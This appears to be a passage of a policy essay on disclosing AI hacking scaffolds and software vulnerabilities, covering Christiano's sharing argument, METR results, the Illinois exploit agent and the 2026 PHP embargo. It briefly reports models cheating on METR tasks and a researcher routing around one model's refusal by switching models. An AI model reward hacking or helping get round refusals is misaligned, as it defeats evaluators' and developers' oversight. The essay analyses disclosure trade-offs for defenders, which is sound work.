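Paul Christiano, who had helped to start ARC Evals, thought that the team should share more. At its request he set out his reasons in an essay, speaking only for himself. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, defended publishing test tasks, results, and discussions of what agents do well and badly. He included details of an agent's design if they were hard to separate from the results and offered only small improvements on existing agents. His argument runs roughly as follows:

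1. Better public understanding of AI capabilities makes dangerous surprises less likely. A lab that underestimates its model will spend too little on securing it, and governments respond mainly to capabilities they know about. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.
2. Progress on agents now uses up gains that would otherwise come later. Companies were spending billions on larger models and perhaps far less on agents, which could leave a stock of easy improvements for somebody to pick up suddenly once models were powerful.
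3. Other people will find general methods anyway. Several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning, within two months of GPT-3's release.
4. So sharing does more good than harm. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times the costs.

His second premise comes with some arithmetic. Suppose that better agents speed up AI progress by one day now. Christiano guessed that this would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9. He also thought that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much later, and perhaps more, because researchers could study the dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying attention. If r is the share of the day that comes back and v is the value of a later day compared with one now, the net effect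 in today's days is rv − 1:

| Share recovered (r) | Later day worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

Christiano's central guesses come out at exactly zero, so he called himself ambivalent about speeding up agents, though he leaned towards thinking it good. He strongly discouraged anyone from doing it on purpose to improve safety. The much more favourable ratio of five to ten applies to sharing information about capabilities, which speeds up agents only as a side effect.

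*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* has two important limits for someone who discovers a dangerous scaffold. Christiano wrote mostly about the risk that AI systems might take over, and hardly discussed criminals using them. He also defended releasing small improvements, whereas the hard disclosure cases involve large ones. One commenter on the essay wrote that if an analysis ever produced a large advance, researchers should be ready to reconsider whether to keep sharing such work.

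### Does understanding require the method?

The claim that public testing prevents surprises has held up fairly well. Google's Project Naptime, for example, showed that Meta's hacking tests had been falsely reassuring. METR's measurements have also given outsiders a running estimate of what agents can do, something they hardly had in 2023.

However, the premise is a stronger argument for publishing results than for publishing methods. A government official deciding whether to worry about AI hacking needs to know how many systems the agent broke into, and has little use for the prompt. The proposal to Broadley, to release the tests but withhold the agent, would have served that official almost as well as releasing both. The method matters more to evaluators, who need it to repeat their own tests, and to sceptics who doubt the result. Someone who discovers a method can share it with evaluators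 privately, but sceptics are harder to satisfy, as the Illinois case below illustrates.

Secrecy can also mislead the people it is meant to help. Another participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay had expected programs like Auto-GPT and thought that they had surprised many safety researchers. On this view, safety researchers who don't discuss agent methods with each other may fall behind people who build agents and talk freely. The commenter still favoured keeping most existing restrictions.

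### Did early progress use up later gains?

Agents have improved faster since 2023, whereas progress might have slowed by now if that year's work on agents had only brought later gains forward. METR tracks progress with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at about four minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 89 days since 2024.

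These figures do not refute Christiano, because he was comparing the actual world with one in which people had worked less on agents early on, and nobody can observe that other world. Labs have also improved the models themselves, so much of the growth may not come from scaffolds. The estimates also depend partly on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

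A narrower comparison is more favourable to him. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the labs' own coding agents got more out of their models than METR's scaffolds did. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is the basic agent loop. The other, Triframe, asks for advice before each step, generates several actions, uses separate calls to the model to rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one. METR resampled the results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

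So METR had missed little general improvement from the labs' heavy investment in these products, at least with those two models and on tasks without a human user. This is roughly what one would expect if people had already found the easy gains. But scaffolds can still produce large jumps on particular tasks, as one did for OpenAI's Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and somebody could find a scaffold that produces a jump of that size in hacking.

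Commenters also questioned the premise. One pointed out that people who work on agents now will be better at building them later, so early work might recover less time than Christiano supposed. Another noted that his reasoning assumes the next jump in capabilities won't be catastrophic, because time recovered later is worth nothing after a disaster. The reasoning is also hard to apply to hacking, because it is based on days of preparation, and slower progress in two years doesn't help the victims of an attack next month. Publishing a hacking scaffold could still serve as an early warning while models are weak enough for the damage to be limited, but that is a different argument, and anyone who finds one would have to weigh the warning against the likely attacks.

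### Would somebody else have found it?

LangChain is decent evidence for repeated discovery, because its developers started before ARC Evals published anything. Broadley's agent is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was reproducing a report that described which tasks were possible and roughly what kind of agent could do them. Knowing that something works makes it much easier to find, so his success is better evidence of how quickly a programmer can follow an announcement than of how soon he would have had the idea without one.

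Christiano's examples, writing out reasoning and calling a model in a loop, are also very general methods that many users would try. He expected detailed work on particular products to usually matter more than general innovations. Later experiments suggest the same about scaffolds, since the improvements outsiders can still make are probably specialised procedures. Others could take much longer to rediscover a procedure that depends on years of experience with one kind of software flaw, but none of these cases gives an estimate of how long.

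One of Christiano's commenters treated whether others would soon build the same thing anyway as the main question. If they would, the commenter argued, testing it seems clearly good, but building a better version that nobody would otherwise have tried is probably a bad idea. Someone who finds a technique usually can't tell which case applies. Asking a few well-informed people in confidence might help, because an evaluator may know that three other groups have already reported the same technique.

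### Were readable agents safer?

Another reason Christiano was relaxed about agents was that the 2023 type broke its work into steps that people could read and check. He thought this was an unusually safe way to build a powerful system, and that such agents might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating at the task instead of doing it.

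A critic in the same forum discussion doubted that agents would stay readable. The critic expected labs to train models directly on long, complicated tasks, which would move more of the planning inside the model. Christiano replied that people were mostly getting better performance by having models imitate human reasoning one step at a time, and offered to bet that this would continue. A third participant pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and that performed worse in tests when parts of its scaffold were removed. The participant expected that someone would often build a clumsy but workable scaffold before any lab trained a model to do the same job.

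Both sides were partly right. Scaffolds did give outsiders abilities that the bare models lacked, as Naptime showed for hacking a year later. But strong models can now do many long tasks in a plain loop, and cheating appeared earlier than Christiano had hoped. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of models trying to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores.

In the discussion, Christiano gave two independent reasons for his conclusion, one about the value of understanding capabilities and one about the safety of agents. He said either was sufficient, so by his account the conclusion could stand without the other. Another commenter accepted the first reason but was much less sure of the second. That commenter still supported a good deal of sharing, but wanted great care with anything that might reveal how to make models more capable.

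### When one optimist can publish for everyone

One reader told Broadley, "Beware the Unilateralist's Curse." This problem arises when several people can each take an action on behalf of everyone, such as releasing a secret. Whoever is most optimistic about the action then decides, even if all the others think it unwise.

A careful researcher who finds a dangerous scaffold can't assume that everyone else who finds it will be equally careful. Suppose that n people have found a scaffold that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, that is 41% for five people and 88% for twenty. The true figures would be lower, because researchers read one another's work and tend to share opinions, so their mistakes are not independent.

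Christiano used repeated discovery as a reason to worry less about publishing, since withholding a method achieves little if others will publish it. Repeated discovery also means that more people are in a position to publish a method that should have been withheld. Together, these points suggest that an agreement among several finders is worth more than one finder's silence. Such an agreement requires finders to learn of one another, which is difficult if they stay silent.

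Christiano accepted that small groups should not act against the general view of the risk. He believed that most researchers concerned with AI safety supported sharing, and said that evidence of majority opposition would make him more sceptical. ARC Evals also guessed that most supported sharing, but admitted that it had not carefully established this, and it deferred to the reviewers who objected.

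That rule has the opposite fault, because letting any one reviewer block publication leaves the decision to the most worried reviewer. Suppose that a report is harmless and each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one objects, keeping useful information private, is again 41%. Deferring to objectors made sense for ARC Evals as a temporary measure, because it could publish later but could not take back anything it had released. A permanent policy of deferring to them would suppress a lot of harmless work.

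### The Illinois hacking agent

In April 2024 a University of Illinois team that included Daniel Kang released a paper on an agent that attacked software with known flaws. Such flaws remain dangerous because many users are slow to install the patch. The team collected 15 of them, in websites, Python packages and software for running programs in isolation. They gave GPT-4 the public description of each flaw, along with a web browser, a command line, a search engine and tools for writing and running code.

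With up to five attempts at each, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time on average and cost about $3.52. Without the public descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none even with the descriptions.

The agent consisted of 91 lines of code, because LangChain supplied the loop. The team described the general design but withheld the 1,056-token prompt, which it offered to provide on request. According to the paper's ethics statement, the team had told OpenAI about the findings before publication, and OpenAI had asked it not to release the prompts publicly. The team reported no other response from OpenAI, such as a new restriction on the model.

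It is hard to say how much protection this gave. Anyone could have written a similar loop, and the paper also suggested that a planning step and helper agents would improve performance. But prompts can matter a lot, as Google found in Project Naptime when it added a single sentence to one. The Illinois team suspected that its prompt was the main reason its agent did better than one that Google DeepMind researchers had tested, but it couldn't confirm this because those researchers had not released the details of their agent either.

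Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, thought the result was much less impressive than it sounded. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he found that working attacks for 11 of the flaws were publicly available online. Most were only a few lines long, and the official database entry for each flaw linked to them. Since the agent could search the web, it might have found an existing attack and run it. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no web access, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public attacks contained.

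Rohlf complained that nobody could check whether GPT-4 had worked out the attacks or copied them, because the team had published none of its prompts, code or model outputs. A log of the pages the agent had visited would have resolved much of the question, and by the team's account, OpenAI had asked it to withhold only the prompts. Publishing logs carries some risk, which is why ARC Evals had removed its transcripts. But the team could perhaps have published a shortened log, or asked an independent researcher to inspect the full one and report on it.

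Rohlf also rejected the ethical argument for secrecy. He thought that releasing the material would endanger nobody, that one should assume attackers already have similar tools, and that hiding information deprives defenders of what they need. If he was right that the agent mostly combined existing attacks, there was little to protect. But if a scaffold produced new attacks, there could be more to protect, and his assumption that attackers already have similar tools would need evidence.

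Rohlf's broader judgement in 2024, that there was little evidence AI agents could discover or exploit complex or new flaws, has not lasted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Illinois researchers went on to build teams of agents that exploited flaws unknown to the public. Anthropic later gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working attacks without human help. These results make the danger plainer, but the objection about verification still stands because they don't show whether GPT-4 had copied its attacks in 2024.

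A researcher who announces an alarming result but withholds all the evidence may get publicity without being believed, and defenders may reasonably ignore the warning. The researcher could avoid much of this by first sharing the evidence with an independent checker who is free to say publicly what they confirmed.

### AISLE's case for open release

In April 2026, AISLE published the scanner that had found a roughly 26-year-old error in FreeBSD using a very cheap model. Fort wrote, "You don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws." He argued that the flaws were already in the code, so the people who maintain it should have the means to look for them. Anthropic was then offering Mythos by invitation only, and Fort thought the work was too important to depend on a single model, company or coalition.

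This reasoning is persuasive where maintainers can run the tool and fix what it finds, as they often can with software. They also need time to separate real flaws from false alarms, and they need to do so before attackers use the same tool. Fort did not estimate whether maintainers would finish first. He also did not describe any outside review like the one that had stopped ARC Evals. He said the scans and tests took a weekend, and he released the scanner with the results.

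Releasing this tool may have been an easier decision than releasing a better one. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier, and it would have helped someone who already had a good coding agent less than someone who had nothing. His argument is less useful for deciding whether to release a scaffold far ahead of anything the public has, because attackers would also gain more from it.

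AISLE did keep some details private. It reported the 26-year-old error to FreeBSD's security team and withheld the details while the team investigated. To prove later what it had known, it published a hash of its technical write-up, a short string of characters calculated from the text. The hash does not reveal the text, but once AISLE publishes the write-up, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Fort took this practice from Anthropic. Someone who discovers a better scaffold could also publish a hash to establish a claim to the discovery without revealing the method, although the hash would prove only that the document existed, not that the scaffold works.

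AISLE treated the flaw differently from the tool that found it. It could keep quiet about the flaw until FreeBSD's developers had dealt with it, but it had no comparable event to wait for with the scanner.

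## What did the security community learn from disclosing software vulnerabilities?

AISLE knew how to handle the FreeBSD flaw because software researchers already have rules for that situation, which they developed through a long dispute. At first, researchers told only the software's makers, many of whom did nothing. Then researchers began telling everyone, which got flaws fixed but also gave attackers instructions. Most finders now report privately and set a deadline for publishing. In 2026 that compromise has come under pressure because people using AI can turn a hint into a working attack much faster than before.

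### How full disclosure began

In the early years of computer networks, someone who found a flaw would usually tell the maker quietly. From 1988, they could also report it to CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which checked each report, alerted the makers and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) explained in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that this worked badly because CERT would not publish without a fix, so a maker could ignore a report and keep the flaw secret with little harm to itself. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public or ran smear campaigns against people who had announced only that a flaw existed.

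Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant posting all the details of a flaw on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with code that demonstrated the attack. Schneier thought this was necessary because makers would deny that a vaguely described flaw was real, and would call a precisely described one theoretical if it came without code. Demonstration code also let other people check whether a patch worked.

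Schneier compared the two approaches using what he called the window of exposure. If you plot the danger from one flaw over time, the total exposure is the area under the curve. Danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and jumps when somebody writes an automatic attack tool, because people with no skill can then exploit the flaw. It falls after a patch comes out, but never to zero, since many users don't install patches.

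The dispute over publishing vulnerabilities was largely about how much publication speeds up fixes and how much it helps attackers. Suppose a flaw kept secret poses a danger of 1 per day and takes 300 days to fix, while publishing it raises the danger to 5 per day but gets it fixed in 40 days. The total exposure is 300 with secrecy and 200 with publication, so publication is better. If publication instead raises the danger to 10 per day, its total exposure is 400 and secrecy is better.

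### Culp and Schneier in 2001

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed full disclosure for a series of computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that had done billions of dollars of damage in a year. Each worm used a flaw that somebody had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting, and some contained the same code and file names as those instructions.

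Culp also argued that publishing instructions didn't achieve what its supporters wanted. Administrators didn't need to understand an attack to install a patch. Fear of attack hadn't made them install patches either, as the worms spread even though some fixes had been available for as much as a year. And if openness led to attacks, software makers would become less open. He wanted researchers to work with the maker until a patch was ready, then publish which products were affected, what an attacker could do and how to stay safe.

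Culp had compared full disclosure to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that the fire was real, since the flaws existed whether or not anyone described them, and attackers had sometimes known of them for months or years before the software's maker did. In his view, about eight years of full disclosure had turned an industry that ignored security into one that fixed flaws as fast as it could. He also pointed out that Culp had asked researchers to keep quiet without promising that Microsoft would fix what they reported.

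Culp and Schneier each had evidence for only part of their case. The worms showed that attackers copy published code, but Culp did not count the flaws that makers had fixed because of publication. The worms also attacked flaws that already had patches, so they are better evidence about slow patching than about publishing before a fix exists. Schneier gave no figures for the improvement he described, and makers might have improved anyway as their customers came to depend on the internet.

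The two sides of the debate over full disclosure agreed more than the tone of their essays suggests. Schneier, a prominent defender of full disclosure, thought that people who found flaws should give software makers a few weeks' notice before publishing them, and that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody could easily fix them and exploiting them would cause serious harm. A scaffold that is very good at hacking could fall under that exception.

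### Deadlines as the compromise

CERT, now called CERT/CC, had already moved towards a compromise. In 2000 it adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the maker had a patch. It allowed exceptions for unusual cases, such as a flaw that attackers were already using or one that required changes to a technical standard. A deadline gives the maker both time to write a patch and a reason to finish it. It works only if makers believe it will be enforced, which is why Schneier wanted finders to name a date and keep to it. He was less happy that CERT gave paying subscribers the information immediately, since that created a privileged group.

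Google's Project Zero, which began work in 2014, chose 90 days. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers whose patch was almost ready. In 2021 it also began to hold back technical details for a time after a patch, so that users could install it. The resulting rules are as follows:

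| Situation | When Project Zero publishes the technical details |
|---|---|
| The maker releases a patch within 90 days | 30 days after the patch |
| The maker has no patch after 90 days | Day 90, unless the maker gets the grace period |
| Attackers already use the flaw, and the maker patches it within 7 days | 30 days after the patch |
| Attackers already use the flaw, and the maker has no patch after 7 days | Day 7, or up to three days later on request |

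In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, it now announces which maker received the report, which product is affected, when it sent the report and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The announcement is mainly for companies that build the affected software into their own products. These companies often learn of a fix late, which leaves their customers exposed after the original maker has fixed the flaw.

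Software makers seem to take the 90-day deadline seriously. Google's Project Zero reported 376 flaws under it between 2019 and 2021, and makers had fixed 351 of them by early 2022. Makers took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Google compiled these figures about its own programme. Most of the makers were also large companies with security staff, so an individual who reports a flaw to a small company can't expect the same response.

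### One disclosure, step by step

With a single maker, coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. The finder looks for the maker's security contact and sends the report privately, with the date on which they intend to publish. If nobody answers, they can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw and decides how serious it is. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes a private report as "a head start", because the recipient still has time to check the claim and decide what to do.
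4. The maker obtains a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw, and agrees a publication date with the finder.
5. The maker writes a patch. The finder often tests it, since a hurried fix may block one form of the attack and miss another.
6. The maker releases the patch with a short notice telling users what to install.
7. The finder publishes the technical details, either at once or after users have had time to update.

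Disclosure becomes much harder when one flaw affects many makers. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026, while auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, the security company Calif found a way for a stranger to take control of a server. Volker Dusch, who worked with the PHP security team on the response, described the next ten weeks to Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*.

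The PHP project publishes source code, but most servers run versions that others have packaged. A fix therefore had to pass through Linux distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, through the ready-made server images on Docker Hub, and then through images built from those. The team also helped prepare fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports. It didn't know whom to contact at some large hosting companies, so OpenAI and the security company Wiz approached them. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare prepared rules to block the attack, which would protect sites that were slow to update.

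All of these organisations needed the fix, or at least a description of the attack, before the public did. Leaving one out would have exposed its users on release day, but including more organisations increased the risk of a leak. People who find AI flaws face a similar burden when a flaw affects several developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that they have to report it to each developer separately.

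### Does the threat of publication speed up patches?

The best-known study of this question supports Schneier. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the site that ran Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure made a software maker that had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

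If a maker has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw is secret, the average wait is 100 days. Raising the chance to 2.5% cuts the average wait to 40 days.

The study also found that makers responded faster to severe flaws, and that open-source makers responded faster than others. But the study was observational, and a flaw may become public because attackers are already using it, which would also hurry the maker. The estimate is therefore good evidence that publication speeds up responses, but weaker evidence of the size of the effect.

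A deadline puts pressure on a software maker through the prospect of publication, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this to help. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a maker that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The maker typically waits longer than would be best for everyone, because it pays the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of its customers' losses. More time doesn't always produce a better patch in this model, and the public body can correct the delay by shortening the period of secrecy.

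Both results depend on a software maker who can write a patch and chooses when to do so. They don't show that a deadline helps when the recipient has no fix to speed up.

### What attackers do after publication

Culp was right that attackers read what researchers publish. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious programs that used known flaws. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

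Those numbers support both sides. Attackers had quietly used these flaws for most of a year, as Schneier said they did, and then far more attackers joined in. But the study could count only attacks that left a recognisable file. And attackers had already found all 18 flaws, so the study can't show what happens when a researcher publishes a flaw that no attacker knew about.

Patches can reveal flaws too, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the maker fixed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that record what attackers do. Attacks fell after a maker patched a flaw that was already public, but when the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks rose sharply before declining.

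*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that finders published in full with flaws they disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier first attacks and to attacks on more targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger when many flaws were appearing at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. If this is right, withholding details mainly gives defenders time, which helps them most when they have a lot of other work.

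### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of how often different people independently find the same vulnerability. They were *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research institute RAND, and *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris.

| | RAND | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 200 working attacks that a private group had kept between 2002 and 2016 | More than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android and OpenSSL |
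| What counted as rediscovery | Somebody else disclosed the flaw publicly | Somebody else reported the same flaw |
| Rediscovery within 90 days | Less than 1% | 20% (Android only) |
| Rediscovery within a year | About 5.7% | 15% to 20% |

Someone who kept 100 flaws secret for 90 days could expect other people to find about one of them under the lower estimate, or about 20 under the Android figure.

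The studies differ largely because they looked at different flaws. RAND's private group kept flaws that it could turn into working attacks, and these were probably harder to find than average. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching with similar tools, often for rewards from the makers. The studies also counted different kinds of rediscovery. RAND could detect only rediscoveries that became public, so its figure misses anyone who found the same flaw and kept it secret, including other governments and criminals. Herr and colleagues could see repeated reports that makers received privately, but they too missed people who reported nothing.

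Neither figure is a safe guide to 2026. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits audited PHP and found the same flaws as Calif. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws had been there for more than a decade. The groups were not fully independent, since Calif was working under OpenAI's programme. Still, flaws can apparently go for years with very little chance of being rediscovered, until a new tool lets several people find them within a few months. Anyone who finds a flaw thanks to a newly released model should assume that others are trying the same thing with it.

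### Makers who threatened or stalled

Disclosure deadlines have not stopped every company from attacking people who find flaws in its products. In 2001 Niels Ferguson found a flaw in an Intel system for protecting digital video, but withheld it because he feared prosecution under an American copyright law. Intel called the flaw theoretical. Schneier pointed out that customers deciding whether to buy the system had to trust either Ferguson or Intel, because they could not check for themselves. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from a security company and told a conference how to take control of Cisco's routers. Cisco and his former employer sued him, although Cisco had already released a fix for the flaw he used.

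A maker can also delay a fix without bad intent, as the PHP developers did. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of the work on the language, gives an unusually frank account in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, and Greig quote it at length. A core developer noticed one of the two flaws in 2024 while fixing a different problem. Somebody suggested how an attacker might use it, but nobody found a practical way to do it, and the developers put clearer problems first.

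The security team considered several repairs. One would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintained. The small team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing badly, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

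No outsider had set a deadline in 2024. After Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, the foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority, and it was ready in about ten weeks. The demonstration prompted action that a theoretical warning had not, much as Schneier had said in 2001. Showing the attack privately to the maintainers was enough, so Calif did not have to publish it.

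### Embargoes that leaked

Embargoes tend to fail when many people have to keep them. In June 2017, Project Zero privately told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later called Spectre and Meltdown. These flaws in how processors predict what to do next let one program read another's private data. Processors had worked this way for many years, yet several other research groups found the same problems within months.

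The fix required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services, so the participants extended the secrecy well beyond 90 days and planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers review code in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. In late December, an AMD engineer strongly hinted at the reason in a message. The Register, a technology news site, reported the problem on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

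The secrecy had also kept the flaws from people who needed to prepare for them. Smaller cloud companies learned of them from the news, as did the American government's computer emergency team, which Intel had not told. A longer embargo gave insiders more time to prepare but did not add to the few hours everyone else had.

The PHP embargo lasted about ten weeks, then broke down in less than a day. Constantin reports that the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating on social media at around 15:00 UTC on 20 October 2026, with a false severity score and the wrong release time. The foundation moved the release up from 22 to 21 October but could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. At about 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The company deleted the video, but copies spread. According to Greig, the video revealed more details and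 sped up other people's attempts to build the attack.

Then Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software images, released fixed versions of PHP at 07:41 the next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time. Barnes (2026) sets out both sides in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the early release by saying that his company had found the flaw with very little effort, much was already public, and other companies had confirmed real attacks. He said that disclosure guidelines allow early release once attacks have begun. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and nobody had confirmed a successful attack. The two also disagreed about whether Chainguard had warned anyone.

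There had been some attempts. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one on 17 October, four days before the patches, and Arghire (2026) gives the same date in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. But by the time of the release, the foundation's security team had not found an attack that worked. Barnes concludes that Chainguard was wrong, because someone is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe would never last. The argument is persuasive as a rule for future cases, although nobody has shown that the six hours caused any harm.

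Close to 100 organisations were observing this embargo, so the unilateralist's curse was a serious problem. Even if each independently had only a 1% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one would was about 63%. A group that size needs to agree in advance who may end the embargo and what counts as evidence of an attack.

Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but that there was no sign of mass exploitation. Whittaker judged four days later that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacks. Firewall rules and emergency updates may have prevented mass exploitation,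 or the attack may have been hard to use on ordinary servers.

Many servers will stay vulnerable whatever the maintainers do. One analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them were visibly running a version too old to receive updates from the project. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

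### How AI shortens embargoes

Chainguard's own discovery of the flaw is more worrying for the future of embargoes than its early release. Lorenc says that one of the original researchers told the company on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model, with a basic prompt asking it to look for serious vulnerabilities. The company received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched.

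Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, saw something similar with cohttp, a library for building web servers in the OCaml language. According to Willison (2026), fixes for flaws in OCaml projects used to draw attempted attacks after a few days, so maintainers could reasonably take a week or two to issue a release. But about ten minutes after the cohttp patch went up for public discussion, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving suspicious requests of a kind meant to make a server return private files. He inferred that automated programs were monitoring public code for signs of a fix.

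The timing alone does not prove this. Scanners send requests like these to web servers all the time, and Willison does not say how many arrived on an ordinary day. Madhavapeddy's own test is stronger evidence. He showed that his coding agents could find a flaw from a slight hint, and when Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. One lab's refusals will not slow an attacker much if another company's model will do the same task.

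These cases raise doubts about Project Zero's early notices. A notice that names the maker and the product reveals about as much as Chainguard's tip did. Chainguard is a skilled company and had reason to think the flaw was serious, so others might have failed with the same information. The size of the product also matters, because a notice about a small library could direct an agent to a few thousand lines of code, while one about Windows leaves far more to search. Project Zero designed its 2025 trial on the view that a notice without technical details would not materially help attackers. That view now needs testing, perhaps by giving agents a set of such notices and measuring how many of the flaws they find.

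The same tools are also flooding maintainers with reports. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote on a programming forum that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three-quarters contained something worth examining. Getting a CVE number through GitHub used to take two or three days but was now taking three to four weeks, so he had to release fixes without one. Lorenc says Chainguard has been working through hundreds of disclosures a day.

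Maintainers therefore have less time for each flaw just as secrecy is becoming harder to keep. Shortening the embargo reduces the chance of a leak, but PHP's distributors were still packaging the fix after ten weeks. Preparing patches in private would keep attackers from seeing them early, but it would also remove the public review that many open-source projects rely on to catch mistakes. Madhavapeddy thinks that existing open-source embargoes cannot work when flaws are found this quickly and that projects need new processes. PHP's early work with firewall companies is a partial solution, because a blocking rule can protect a site before its owner installs the fix.

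## What happens when attack tools are published openly?

For a scaffold that makes models better at hacking, the history of attack tools is a closer precedent than the history of single vulnerabilities. PHP's developers could reduce the danger from their flaw by fixing it and getting servers updated, but general attack tools and hacking scaffolds exploit weaknesses in many organisations' systems. No single company can remove all those weaknesses, so a 90-day deadline wouldn't put pressure on anyone.

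Security professionals have published attack tools for more than twenty years, mostly for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. Since 2025, some have included AI agents. Criminals certainly use published attack tools, but it is much harder to say how many attacks happened because somebody published a tool.

### Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike

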